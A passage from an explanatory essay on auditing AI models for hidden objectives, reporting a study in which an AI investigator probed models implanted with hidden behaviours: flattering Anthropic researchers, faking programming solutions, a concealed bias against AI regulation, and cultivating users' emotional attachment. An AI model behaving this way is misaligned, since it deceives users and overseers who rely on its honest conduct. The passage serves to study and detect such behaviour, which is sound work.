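One of the better outside methods revealed part of a model's training history by having it write the user's side of a conversation. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the internal methods helped. But when the model wrote the user's side, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had contained such people. The investigator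 then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had implanted it.

Internal methods sometimes failed even when they produced relevant evidence. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems, it found features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for faked solutions. The change meant to make models honest often made them report misbehaviour they didn't engage in, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

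These results don't show that behaviour is a better guide than internals in general. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the same tools. They also warn that implanting a narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so objectives that develop gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

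Finding a behaviour is also different from finding an objective. An investigator passes this test by discovering that a model flatters people, but the model might do so because it aims to please, because it aims at high ratings, or out of a habit with no further aim. To decide between these explanations, the investigator would have to find a situation where they predict different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall. Internal evidence is most useful when it suggests which situation to try. In one group of models, the investigator discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The investigator had used the autoencoder to identify regulation as a topic to ask about, and then confirmed the bias through its own questions.

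### When a user has reason to care

The user of a system may have no reason to ask which objective it pursues. If the coin in a game always lies at the end of the level, an agent that pursues the end is as useful as one that pursues the coin. The objective matters in practice when the system will face untested conditions in which the possible objectives lead to different actions.

An invented example shows how much it might matter. A firm plans to give an assistant 10,000 tasks. After one informative test, it is 95 per cent sure that the assistant has the right objective. With the wrong one, the assistant would act differently in one task in a thousand, at a cost of $5,000 each time. The expected loss is

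0.05 × 10,000 × 0.001 × $5,000 = $2,500.

If the firm could replace a bad assistant at no cost, it should pay up to $2,500 for an inspection that was certain to reveal the objective. If a mistake cost $5 million, it should pay up to $2.5 million. An inspection that would often miss a wrong objective is worth less. In reality the firm would have to guess how often the two objectives lead to different actions, since it knows least about the tasks it hasn't tested.

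Other users want the system to have a certain motive for its own sake. One hidden behaviour in AuditBench was steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached. Suppose a lonely man talks every evening to an assistant that does this, and its kindness never harms him. He might still want an assistant that chose its words for his good rather than to keep him attached. He needn't believe that it has feelings, since a system can have an objective without them.

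If the two assistants rank their actions differently, there must be some possible situation in which they would act differently. For example, if his sister invited him for the summer, one might encourage him to go while the other found reasons for him to stay home. If she never invites him, he will never see the difference. The firm would then have no reason to pay for an inspection, but he might have one, because he wants an assistant that would have encouraged him to go.
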